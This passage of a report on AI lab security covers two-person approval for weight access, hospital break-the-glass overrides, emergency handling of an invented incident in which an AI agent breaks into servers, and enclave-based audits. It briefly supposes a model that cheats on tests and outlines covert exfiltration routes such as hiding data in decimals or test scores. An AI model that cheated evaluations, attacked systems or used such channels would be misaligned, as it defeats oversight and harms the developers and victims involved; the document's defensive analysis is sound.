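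Both approvers should see the whole request and be able to refuse it on any ground. If one judged only whether the research needs the material and the other only whether the arrangements are secure, specialists could do each job better, but only one person would be looking for the problem in a request that is bad in only one respect.

Requiring two independent approvers also blocks more legitimate work. If each wrongly refuses 5% of proper requests, independently of the other, then 9.75% of proper requests fail (1 − 0.95²), nearly twice as many as with one approver. At a bank, this usually delays a repair, but at an AI company it could mean that nobody runs an important safety test before release.

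### Approving access to weights and checkpoints

AI companies already use part of this procedure. Under the ASL-3 security standard described in Anthropic's May 2025 report, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, an employee who needs access to model weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited period. The report presents two-party authorisation as a practice taken from other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic has since revised its wider safety policy, so the details may have changed. OpenAI said in 2024 that access to storage holding its model weights required approval from more than one person, and that this permission expired after a set time.

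Anthropic's rule covers steps 1, 2 and 5 of the bank procedure fairly well, but it is less clear how independent the second person is. Anthropic says the rule "adds peer review", which suggests that a colleague may approve, and a colleague on the same project with the same deadline could be close to the 95% case. Anthropic also says the rule makes it less likely that taking over one account will expose the weights. Even a careless approver can help with that, because a thief who has stolen one password still has to persuade a real person.

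A dishonest researcher is harder to stop. The ASL-3 standard explicitly doesn't promise protection against "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access to them. That includes the people who go through the approval procedure, so two-person approval isn't proof that researchers can't steal weights.

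A researcher might want to fine-tune an unreleased checkpoint to find out whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Under the banks' approach, two people should approve the request. One should be the person responsible for protecting the weights, who is the closest equivalent of a database owner. The other should be a senior researcher from a different team who understands the experiment well enough to notice if it doesn't need the checkpoint. The researcher's manager should confirm that the work is real but shouldn't count as one of the two approvers. Nobody whose bonus or product launch depends on the result should help decide whether to approve the request.

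The request should name the checkpoint, the experiment, the computers it will run on and the date on which the company will delete the modified copy. The copy must be deleted because the expiry of the researcher's permission only ends access to the original. A copy that no longer refuses harmful requests remains dangerous after that, just as Duronio's code stayed on the network after he left.

Some parts of the bank procedure fit research badly. A bank engineer's task often takes an hour, and an approver can tell from the ticket what the engineer should be doing. A researcher may not know days in advance what they will want to try, and fine-tuning may run for days, long after access granted for a repair would expire.

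One way round this is to approve the run separately from the person. The approvers check the code and let an automated account keep access to the checkpoint until the run ends, while the researcher's access expires each evening. Automated accounts also carry risks, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore tells firms to monitor them for suspicious activity. Each account should have a named owner and an end date. Internal AI tools need the same controls, since Binance's attackers used such a tool to move from one engineer's computer to two others.

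Requiring two people to approve every action would also tire the approvers, who would then approve requests without checking them. It makes sense to require two approvals only for access to the weights themselves, access to copies without safeguards, and changes to the systems that hold them. One approval for the whole project could be enough for a researcher who only sends prompts to an unreleased checkpoint and cannot copy it. The customer may need a say in decisions about access to users' conversations.

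### When approval becomes obstruction

The obvious objection to requiring approval is that it gives a company a respectable way to block research it doesn't like. Suppose a safety researcher suspects that a model due for release next month cheats on its tests. The company can obstruct the investigation without forbidding it by asking for a more detailed justification, leaving the request in a queue, or approving three days of access for a job that takes ten. Each of these looks like ordinary caution, and the company can always cite security because losing the model's weights really is dangerous.

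Asking for approval can also warn the people under investigation. A researcher checking whether a team hid bad test results may have to explain this to the head of that team, who owns the records.

The complaint is a good reason to limit the approvers' power, but not to abolish approval. Without approval, anyone who described their work as safety research could get access to the weights, including a thief who had taken over a safety researcher's account. A company needs a procedure in which approvers can refuse a request without delaying the researcher for weeks, and in which somebody else can overrule the refusal.

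Deadlines keep access requests from piling up. The company could, for example, give approvers two working days to answer an ordinary request. If they miss the deadline on a request for model weights, the request should go to the next person up for a decision. It shouldn't be approved automatically, because an attacker could then get access by applying when approvers are away, such as over a holiday weekend. Automatic approval after the deadline is reasonable for less dangerous material, such as the company's internal test results.

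A refusal should include written reasons and, where possible, offer another way to answer the research question. For example, a lab might decline to give a researcher the weights but have its security team run the experiment within days. The people who guard the weights should base their decision on security, not on whether they think the research is a priority.

The researcher should then be able to appeal to someone outside the chain of command, such as a board member with no responsibility for products or an outside reviewer under contract. That person needs the power to order access, since a recommendation is easy to ignore. They should also be able to take a request directly when the normal approver is the subject of the investigation. They shouldn't be able to waive the session recording or the expiry date, because the appeal is about whether the researcher gets access, and those safeguards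 barely hinder the researcher's work.

Appeals are only a partial answer. The company chooses and pays the person who hears them, and that person may defer to a security team that knows far more about the systems. A three-week appeal would also come too late to affect a release two weeks away. The company could reduce that problem by listing every refused or unanswered request for access to the model in the record of each release decision. Executives could still release the model, but they would know which questions nobody had been allowed to investigate.

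## Opening access in an emergency: how hospitals do it

Hospitals let staff open a restricted record without prior approval if they say they need it, and check later whether they did. Two-person approval works when a task can wait, but hospital tasks often can't, and the people who could approve access may be asleep or busy with another patient.

Hospitals start from the opposite default to banks. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, but patient record systems have to allow it, because missing information can harm the patient. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, attributes this observation to the researcher Lillian Rostad.

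### Breaking the glass

Suppose an unconscious man arrives in an emergency department, and the doctor suspects he overdosed on a drug his psychiatrist prescribed. The hospital restricts psychiatric notes to the psychiatric team. When the doctor tries to open them, she sees a warning that she isn't on the list of permitted staff, that the hospital will record the access, and that she may have to justify it.

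If she continues, she has to prove her identity again, usually by re-entering her password. This makes it harder for someone to use a computer that a colleague left logged in. She then picks a reason from a list or types one, and the notes open immediately, without anyone's approval. Meanwhile, the system alerts the hospital's privacy staff, who can later find out whether she was treating the man and why she needed those notes.

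Some Norwegian systems end the access after a set time and make the doctor repeat the override for each part of the record. In *TI.2.1.2.8 Extraordinary User Access (Break the Glass) Security Audit Trigger* (2025), HL7, which writes standards for health software, lists what the log should contain, including the date and time, the network address, the user's identity if known, and the reason for the access.

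Someone who has seen the warning can't easily claim they opened the record by accident, and privacy staff can check the reason they gave. If a nurse types "cardiac arrest" to open the record of a neighbour who wasn't in the hospital that week, the false reason is written evidence against her.

The same steps can also deter people from looking when they should. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 14.7% of respondents agreed at least slightly that thinking about the log had stopped them from reading confidential information they needed for their work.

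### What US law requires

US law requires much less than this procedure. The relevant HIPAA rule, 45 CFR 164.312 (*Technical safeguards*), requires hospitals to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency. They must also have a way to record and examine activity in the systems that hold this information, and must give every user a unique name or number.

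The section doesn't mention warnings, stated reasons or alerts to privacy staff. A hospital could probably meet the emergency requirement by keeping the passwords to a few special accounts in a locked cabinet. The US health department proposed extensive changes to the security rules in January 2025, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the final changes are still more than half a year away.

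Hospitals that put break-glass restrictions on all their employees' records are likewise doing more than HIPAA requires. Employees can ask for extra restrictions on their own records, as Henry explains in *Myth or fact?* (2025), an article for the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA recommends using break-glass only for employees who ask, because the extra steps take time that clinicians could spend on patients. The AMA isn't neutral, since it represents the doctors who have to click through the warnings, but there is a good deal of support for its position in hospital logs.

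Software rules leave hospitals similar freedom. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the criteria for certifying record software in the US. As of May 2025, ONC's *Emergency access* (2024) required certified software to let "an identified set of users" reach health information in an emergency. Developers met this requirement by attesting that their software complied. ONC left it to hospitals and other laws to define an emergency and decide who could use the override. It said an emergency could include normal patient care when timely access becomes critical, which makes sense for patients but also covers many ordinary working days.

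### How often hospital staff use it

The best-known evidence comes from Norway. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff overrode restrictions too often, and in too many places, for the overrides to count as exceptions. Staff gave such uninformative reasons that Rostad and Edsberg thought it infeasible to check the logs for misuse.

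Very few of these overrides involve emergencies. Norwegian hospitals commonly have two kinds, which one widely used system calls "green light" and "blue light". Green light is for unforeseen but legitimate work that the ordinary permissions don't cover, and blue light is for emergencies. Hystad reports Rostad's later figures from eight hospitals. In one month, staff there used green light 54,096 times, which accounted for 17% of all record openings, and blue light 67 times.

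Hystad's own data come from Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway. Overrides exist because care is unpredictable, but staff there used them mostly for paperwork. In August and September 2013, they made 33,577 overrides, of which 180 were emergencies. The most common reason was internal checks and quality assurance (10,031), and another 4,375 were for documents that public bodies, lawyers and insurers had ordered. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight.

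Portuguese law lets only a defined group of specialists read genetic test results. In May 2009 the São João hospital in Porto began showing everyone else a pop-up that explained the law and the possible consequences and asked for a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compared the hospital's logs from before and after the change.

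Up to the end of 2012, people outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 5,608 times. They went ahead in 3,071 cases (55%) and gave up in 2,537 (45%). The 45% may overstate the deterrent effect, since some of those who gave up may have closed the window and tried again. Ferreira and colleagues suspected this because the three heaviest users of the override also abandoned it very often.

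Who read the reports also barely changed after the warning was introduced. People outside the group made 842 of the 1,001 successful openings (84%) before it and 3,071 of 3,638 (84%) after it, so the official list of authorised readers had little to do with who read the reports. The study had no comparison group, and the hospital had many more genetic reports in the later period, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures what would have happened without the warning.

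The reasons people gave suggest why. "Urgency" was the most common, at 40%. Of the 1,008 reasons people wrote themselves, 525 amounted to "I'm the patient's doctor and requested the exam". Where that was true, the hospital was making doctors break the glass to see the results of tests they had ordered, but the study didn't verify the reasons.

It is much less clear how many overrides are improper. Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018), in *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, classified more than 60,000 transactions at a large university medical centre as plausible or questionable, so that the data protection officer could concentrate on the questionable ones instead of checking random samples. Hospital staff and outside experts then checked the results by hand. A questionable access may still be legitimate, because a doctor who gives a colleague informal advice may have a good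 reason to open a record and leave no other trace in it. The paper's evidence on how often staff abuse the override is anecdotal, and much of it is about celebrities.

### How the exception becomes routine

Hospitals usually grant permissions by job and department, but patients and work move between departments. The dietitian, the billing clerk and the specialist who gives a second opinion all need records that nobody expected them to need when the rules were written. Each of them can open those records with an override, so nobody urgently needs to fix the rules.

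Software at the Hospital Italiano in Buenos Aires required a justification whenever a user had none of the expected relationships with the patient. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) analysed 20.5 million accesses over a year. About 15% of them, or roughly three million, needed a justification.

Users wrote their own reason about a million times. Dietary staff accounted for 203,693 of these entries, referrals for 131,946 and billing for 124,681. Another 52% were nonsense or acronyms the researchers couldn't decipher. Over the year, users increasingly chose "patient under my care" instead, which took only two clicks. This made the log tidier but probably not more accurate. Alassia and colleagues compare the shift to alert fatigue, in which doctors who see too many warnings stop reading them.

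Routine use of overrides makes abuse harder to find. Suppose ten overrides in a month are improper, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each override. If there are 67 overrides, one person can check them all in less than a day and has a good chance of finding the ten. If there are 54,096, checking them all would take about 4,500 hours, or a month of full-time work for 28 people. A random sample of 500 would have about a 9% chance of including even one of the ten.

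The reasons users give also don't distinguish snooping from legitimate access. One of the heaviest users in Porto chose "urgency" for nearly every access over four years, and doubled their overrides in the second half of that period. This could be a busy doctor whom the hospital should have put on the authorised list, or someone reading genetic results out of curiosity. Snooping is not rare, since between 13.6% and 17.6% of users in the Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites had read confidential information without a professional reason.

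Making the override harder to use can make things worse if staff share passwords instead. Medical Xpress' *A majority of medical professionals improperly share log-in credentials to EMRs* (2017) describes a survey in which most medical staff had used a colleague's password to get into a record system. The log then names the wrong person, which is worse than a lazy reason for the override. *Workarounds to Computer Access*, a study based on interviews and on shadowing clinicians, found that managers often don't notice such habits until there is a breach, and so keep security measures that don't work.

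The opposite remedy is to widen everyone's ordinary permissions. Sørlandet Hospital did some of this when staff complained about the number of overrides, and ended up with broader access than it had wanted. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), instead recommends fitting permissions to the process of care, so that a doctor who orders a test is automatically allowed to see the result. This is harder to build, but it removes routine overrides without opening every record to everyone.

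### Stopping a system and reading its records

Hospitals accept all this because a patient can die within minutes if a doctor has to wait for a colleague to review the request. An AI company can usually pause an agent while someone reviews the request. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, the activity died down once many of the agents' runs had ended.

An AI company therefore needs two emergency powers, one to halt a system and one to read its records. Halting requires little private information, because a responder may need only an account number, a time and the network address the attack came from to find the right agent. Reading the records exposes what a customer wrote, and a company can't undo that the way it can restart a service it halted by mistake.

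The power to halt can therefore go to more people, such as everyone on the night rota. It still needs some limits, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer's database may lose data, and a competitor could send a false report to get someone's agents switched off. Responders should normally pause the agents on one account rather than the whole model, and should keep the agents' memory and files as evidence.

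Whether anyone needs to read something immediately depends on what halting leaves unsolved:

| Incident | What halting achieves | What someone must read immediately |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is breaking into another company's computers | Ends new attacks, but not any program the agent left behind | The agent's commands and connections |
| Someone is copying model weights | Cutting the connection ends the copying | Network and login records, but no conversations |
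| A model is giving many users dangerous instructions | Withdrawing the model or tightening a filter prevents more such answers | Perhaps a few examples, to confirm the fault |
| A user tells a chatbot that he will kill someone tonight | Nothing, because the danger comes from the user | That conversation, and account details that might locate him |
| A researcher suspects that an unreleased model cheats on tests | Usually unnecessary | Nothing; ordinary approval is fast enough |

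The fourth case is the closest to a hospital emergency. A life may depend on someone reading private text within minutes, and switching off the software doesn't help. An override here should give access to one conversation and the relevant account details, since the rest of the user's history usually isn't needed right away.

The first case is urgent for a different reason. Once an agent has stolen passwords or installed a program on a victim's server, pausing the agent doesn't secure the passwords or remove the program. The victim needs to know where to look, and the agent's records may be the quickest way to find out.

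Emergency access is also too slow to stop some harms. The thieves who robbed Binance emptied five wallets of XRP in four minutes, and no responder could have read much in that time. When harm happens that fast, automatic limits on what a system can do are more useful than emergency access to its records.

### A night-time incident

The following incident is invented. It begins at 02:10, when a hosting company, which rents out servers, contacts an AI company's emergency line.

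| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The hosting company reports that an AI agent is trying to break into its servers. It sends the times of the attempts and the addresses they came from. |
| 02:14 | The responder on duty matches the addresses to one customer's account and pauses its three running agents. She has not read any transcripts. |
| 02:20 | Network records link 40 of the account's 1,900 transcripts from that week to the hosting company's servers, and the system flags them. The responder touches her security key, enters the incident number and writes: "Find which servers the agent entered and what it left there." The 40 transcripts open immediately for two hours. She can read them but not download them. |
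| 02:20 | The system calls a privacy officer who reports to a different manager. He sees her reason and the original report. He doesn't have to approve the access, but he can end it. |
| 02:27 | He answers the alert and phones the hosting company to confirm that the report is real. |
| 02:50 | The responder finds that the agent entered two servers and left a program running on one. She gives the hosting company the server's address and the program's name. |
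| 03:25 | Some of the transcripts point to a second customer account. She pauses its agents too, and asks to read 85 of its transcripts. |
| 04:00 | The privacy officer and the manager responsible for user data approve 30 of the 85, those from the hours of the attack. |
| 04:20 | Access to the first 40 transcripts expires. She has opened 31 of them. |
| 10:00 | Someone who took no part in the response compares the log with her stated reason. |

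The wait from 03:25 to 04:00 does little harm because the second account's agents are already paused. A similar wait at 02:20 would have left the unknown program running longer on the victim's server. That is why one person can open the first 40 transcripts alone but needs approval to open more.

The limit of 40 also caps the damage if the responder is dishonest or someone has stolen her account. A second override that night should need approval, or she could read all 1,900 transcripts 40 at a time. The phone call at 02:27 matters too, because an insider who wanted to read a particular customer's transcripts could invent an attack by that customer's agent.

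*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a similar limit for hospitals. The software determines the kind of emergency from verified evidence and releases only the smallest set of clinical records relevant to it. This works only if someone has labelled the records correctly beforehand. An AI company has the same problem, since a filter for one victim's addresses will miss an attack on another victim. The responder therefore needs a quick way to ask for more data.

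A stricter approach would require approval even for the first 40. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that emergency accounts should have no standing permissions, that several people should approve each use, and that each use should immediately alert the security team. It argues that permanently powerful accounts attract attackers, and gives a breach at Microsoft as an example.

The objection to standing permissions is convincing, and the responder above has no such permissions, since her access begins with the override and ends two hours later. Requiring several people to approve access to a small first set of records is harder to justify, because the privacy officer, who took seven minutes to answer, might take forty on another night. For everything beyond that set, requiring approval is more reasonable at an AI company than at a hospital, because the company can usually pause the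 agents while it waits.

The weights stay closed all night, because nobody needs them to find out which servers the agent entered, and the investigation into why it attacked can wait for ordinary approval. The emergency override shouldn't be able to open the weights. If it could, the easiest way to steal them would be to invent an emergency. If someone is copying the weights, responders need to be able to disconnect the machines that hold them, which doesn't require permission to read the files.

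AI companies may be at a disadvantage because hospital staff override access restrictions every day, whereas an AI company's responders may go months without a real emergency. In Hystad's study, even staff who regularly used overrides complained of too little training, and some said that overriding felt like doing something illegal. Responders should practise on invented transcripts and rehearse what to do when the privacy officer doesn't answer.

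### Signs that the override is failing

The hospital studies suggest several things that a company should count every month:

- **The share of accesses that use the override.** If it rises while the number of reported incidents stays the same, staff are probably using the override for ordinary work. At 17%, as in the eight Norwegian hospitals, it is no longer an exception.
- **Copied or empty reasons.** One user in Porto entered the same sentence 124 times, and the log contained six blank reasons even though the system was supposed to require one.
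- **Repeat users.** The three heaviest users in Porto kept overriding the restriction for four years. Someone should have asked them why within the first month, and then either given them ordinary access or told them to stop.
- **Overrides during office hours.** If an approver was at their desk and the agents were on pause, the responder could probably have asked first.
- **Unanswered alerts.** An alert that nobody reads until the following week gives the second person no chance to end an improper session.
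- **A sudden fall in use.** Overrides with a self-written reason fell by almost 60% in Porto in 2012. Ferreira and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had less need to look, were choosing the ready-made reasons, or had found another way to get the information, such as paper copies.

A company that sees these signs should first review its ordinary permissions. Alassia and colleagues used the written reasons to find legitimate kinds of access that the rules had missed, and planned to add them. They also planned to restrict ordinary access to family doctors and registered care teams, while keeping a "blue light button" for emergencies, followed by a quick audit. If an AI company's responders use the emergency override every week to handle reports of misuse, they need a time-limited permission for that job. The remaining overrides should then be few enough for someone to read every one.

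## Letting researchers examine a model without taking a copy

Once a company has approved a request, it has to decide where the researcher will work and what they can take away. The simplest option is to send them the model. In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to get it back. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protections.

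A company can instead let researchers examine its model without giving them a copy. The table lists four ways to do this, from least to most restrictive.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Research it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special programming interface | Prompts and settings from the researcher's own computer | Unfiltered answers, reasoning traces, activations | Testing filters, training probes |
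| Company laptop in a company office | The researcher, and any tools the company lets them install | Notes and findings the company has cleared, and whatever the researcher remembers | Open-ended investigation, with documents and staff to hand |
| Locked environment with no export | The researcher's code and data | Results that a reviewer has released | Long experiments on the weights, including fine-tuning |
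| Trusted execution environment | Encrypted weights from the company and an encrypted test from the auditor | A result both sides agreed on beforehand | Fixed tests that each side wants to hide from the other |

The order reflects how hard it is to take material away, not how much a researcher can see. Someone with a company laptop may see far more than someone using the interface.

Outsiders rarely get any of these. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still found a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

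### A special programming interface

Software developers normally use a model through an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. A research version of that interface can also return the model's activations, or let researchers change them while the model runs. Apollo Research (2026) wants this access for models that recognise when they are being tested.

The weights stay on the company's servers, but everything the interface returns is saved on the researcher's computer, so the company depends on the researcher's security to protect it. Someone who stole the researcher's credentials could collect the same material and use the model's answers to train an imitation of the model, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in 2025 through large numbers of automated queries.

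Activations can give away the weights more directly. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers, x, by a grid of weights, W:

y = Wx

Anyone who sees x and y for enough different inputs can solve for W. If x contains 8,000 numbers, 8,000 sufficiently varied inputs are enough in principle, and a few long documents would supply them. The company should avoid returning the numbers on both sides of the same multiplication. It could return only the layer nearest the output, which gave Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors most of their benefit. But if the interface also returned the raw score for every possible next word, it would come close to exposing the model's final grid of weights.

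*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that exposes signals useful for analysis but not the raw weights, along with a controlled channel for results. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

### Company laptops in a company office

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) listed on-site evaluation as "preferred but currently unfeasible". That assessment is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic now host outside evaluators.

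A researcher with a company laptop can read internal documents, run experiments and question the engineer who wrote the code. The company can block USB drives and personal email, and it can take the laptop back at the end. But the researcher will still remember any training methods they learned, and can bypass most of the laptop's restrictions by photographing the screen, so the company relies heavily on vetting and on the contract.

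This arrangement also exposes the auditor's confidential test prompts to the company, because they are on a laptop that the company controls. The prompts could end up in the training data for the company's next model, which might then pass the test because it was trained on the questions.

### A locked environment with no export

In a locked environment, the researcher uses a remote screen to work on computers that hold the model, with downloads, copying and internet access switched off. Their code is checked before it goes in, and results stay inside until a reviewer releases them. Fine-tuning fits this arrangement well because the altered copy stays where the company can delete it.

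A researcher can still photograph the screen or hide information in a result. For example, the last few decimals in a long table of measurements could encode part of a file, and a reviewer would be unlikely to notice. Releasing a chart or a few rounded totals is safer than releasing a large file of raw numbers.

The researcher worries instead that the company, which decides what goes into the environment, could leave out or alter an awkward record. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a partial solution. The company gives the outside verifier a signed hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each piece of evidence. The verifier can later pick a random sample, and the company must put the originals into a secure environment for examination. If the company has altered one, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier holds. This can't help with a record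 that the company never hashed.

### What a speed limit protects

A company can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold its weights. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections describes controls of this kind. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the only way out has a limit of one megabyte per second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

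Inside the machine, the same file has to move much faster. With encryption on, Verma and Drean measured about 15 gigabytes per second between a processor and a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models (*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, 2026). At that speed, a terabyte takes about 67 seconds. The limit therefore has to apply to data leaving the secure environment, where it won't slow the model down.

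The limit works because weights are enormous, so it does nothing for small secrets:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|
| One page describing a training method | 3 kilobytes | 0.003 seconds |
| A finished probe | 16 kilobytes | 0.016 seconds |
| One layer's activations for 3,000 transcripts | 48 gigabytes | 13 hours |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 250 gigabytes | 2.9 days |
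| Full weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days |

The probe and activation figures assume 8,000 two-byte numbers per token (a word or part of a word) and 1,000 tokens per transcript. Given these figures, researchers should probably train probes inside the environment and take out only the finished probe.

A thief could avoid most of the 11.6 days by compressing the model, though this would reduce its quality somewhat, and could copy ten times as fast by using ten accounts with separate limits. Even a single channel running from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday would move 227 gigabytes, most of the compressed file. The company therefore needs an alarm that someone answers at weekends, and a limit on the total amount of data that leaves as well as on the speed. A total of 100 megabytes per project, or 0.01% of the full weights, would be plenty for charts and probes.

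The limit on outgoing data would still leave room for thirty thousand copies of the page about the training method. Only a person who reads what leaves, or a rule that keeps the researcher from seeing the page, can protect it.

### Running a private test on private weights

In the first three arrangements, the company can usually see what the researcher is doing, which is a problem for auditors who want to keep their test questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can hide the questions from the company and the weights from the auditor.

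The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains that the processor works on unencrypted data inside the enclave and encrypts it again before writing it to main memory. Anyone who inspects that memory, including the cloud company that owns the machine, should see only encrypted data. The chip also contains secret numbers, set at the factory, which it uses to sign a statement about the software it is running.

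Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for using such an enclave, and Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a similar one. In outline, it works like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on the test and on what it will release, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.
2. One of them starts the enclave. Trask and colleagues' design gives that party no special power except to switch it off.
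3. The enclave takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. It also creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key for decrypting that data.
4. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the public key.
5. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. They compare the fingerprints with those they get by building the published software themselves. A random number in the request prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as new.
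6. The company encrypts the weights for this enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test questions.
7. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the agreed result. It then shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

Schnabl and colleagues add a receipt that ties the result to what the enclave tested:

receipt = signature(fingerprint of model, fingerprint of test code, fingerprint of test data, result)

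The company can publish the receipt without revealing the weights or the questions. The receipt doesn't prove that customers use the same model, since a company could submit a well-behaved version for testing and sell another. Schnabl and colleagues would therefore also run the public service in an enclave that would load only a model whose fingerprint matched the receipt, which is a much bigger commitment for the company than allowing one audit.

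Companies may also want to hide the code that runs the model, which makes step 5 harder. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### The trials so far

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) rehearsed such a test with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for these tests. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once everything was set up, and each side could approve or refuse the computations. The rehearsal put no secrets at risk because it used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions.

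Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights. The auditing institute AVERI used unreleased prompts about subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons, supplied by MLCommons, a group that produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

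The protection was weaker than the seven steps suggest. Google's engineers couldn't practically remove all the proprietary code, so the auditors couldn't inspect everything that ran, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild some of the published software exactly, and Google's own services signed and checked the statement of what was running. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these problems. An enclave normally protects users from the cloud company, unless that company colludes with the chip's manufacturer, but here Google both ran the cloud and owned the model under test. An auditor worried about Google would have more reason to trust a trial on another company's cloud.

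The largest of these trials used GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain recorded the model's activations inside an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services, and Verma and Drean's measurements also come from Tinfoil.

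| Source | Model | Hardware | Cost of using an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | Ordinary processors, no GPU | 2.2 times the price per token |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | Eight H200 GPUs | 6.7% more time in normal use, 33.4% when recording activations |
| Trask and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed | One H100 GPU | Under 5%, a figure from the manufacturer, NVIDIA |
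| Verma and Drean | Several, including Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters | Up to eight B300 or H200 GPUs | About 1% to over 100% more delay per token; training 18% to 32% slower |

Schnabl and colleagues' figure understates the cost of their prototype because it compares running a model on ordinary processors with an enclave ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens) and without one ($2.61). Running it the usual way, on a GPU without an enclave, cost $0.12, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

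The GPU trials vary so much because of how the software communicates with the GPU. Calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed, but everything sent between the GPU and the main processor has to be encrypted. Software normally records the hundreds of operations needed for each token and replays them with one instruction. The tool that Pour Demain used to capture activations can't work with a recording, so the processor has to send each operation separately, and encryption delays each one.

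The tool causes most of the delay in that kind of research. In another of Pour Demain's comparisons, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. Researchers who already accept the tool's delay have little reason to reject the enclave over speed.

### What enclaves can't guarantee

An enclave is only as secure as its chip. Schnabl and colleagues list several known kinds of attack, including side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. They point out that the parties could run the same audit on several makes of chip and choose which result to trust. This would make a false result harder to pass off but a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave would expose the weights and the questions.

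Larger models bring further difficulties. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it was far smaller than the one-terabyte model in the bandwidth example. Models with trillions of parameters need many connected machines, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Splitting a model across several GPUs can also leave data unencrypted as it moves between them. Verma and Drean report that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H200s in the GLM-5.1 trial, doesn't encrypt the links between GPUs, though the newer Blackwell generation does.

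Computation may not be the main obstacle, since Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck. Every new test needs approval, so an enclave suits an auditor with a fixed set of questions much better than an investigator who often changes direction.

An auditor could leak secrets through a test even if its only output is a single agreed number. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can hold about 10 bits of information. If the auditor slipped code into the test that encoded stolen data in the score, leaking a one-page secret of 24,000 bits would take about 2,400 runs, and leaking a terabyte of weights would take 800 billion. The company can prevent theft of a short secret by reading the test code carefully, rounding the score and limiting the number of runs. Even a score with no hidden data may be sensitive,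 for instance if it reveals that a model is unusually good at helping with a particular weapon.

Many audits also need more than a score. In the Gemini trial, AVERI decrypted the model's full responses so that its staff could judge them. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests running an openly available AI model inside the enclave as the auditor. That model could read the confidential material and release only a verdict. Less information would leave the enclave, but people would have to trust the verdict without being able to check the evidence for it.

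### Leaks through contractors and evaluators

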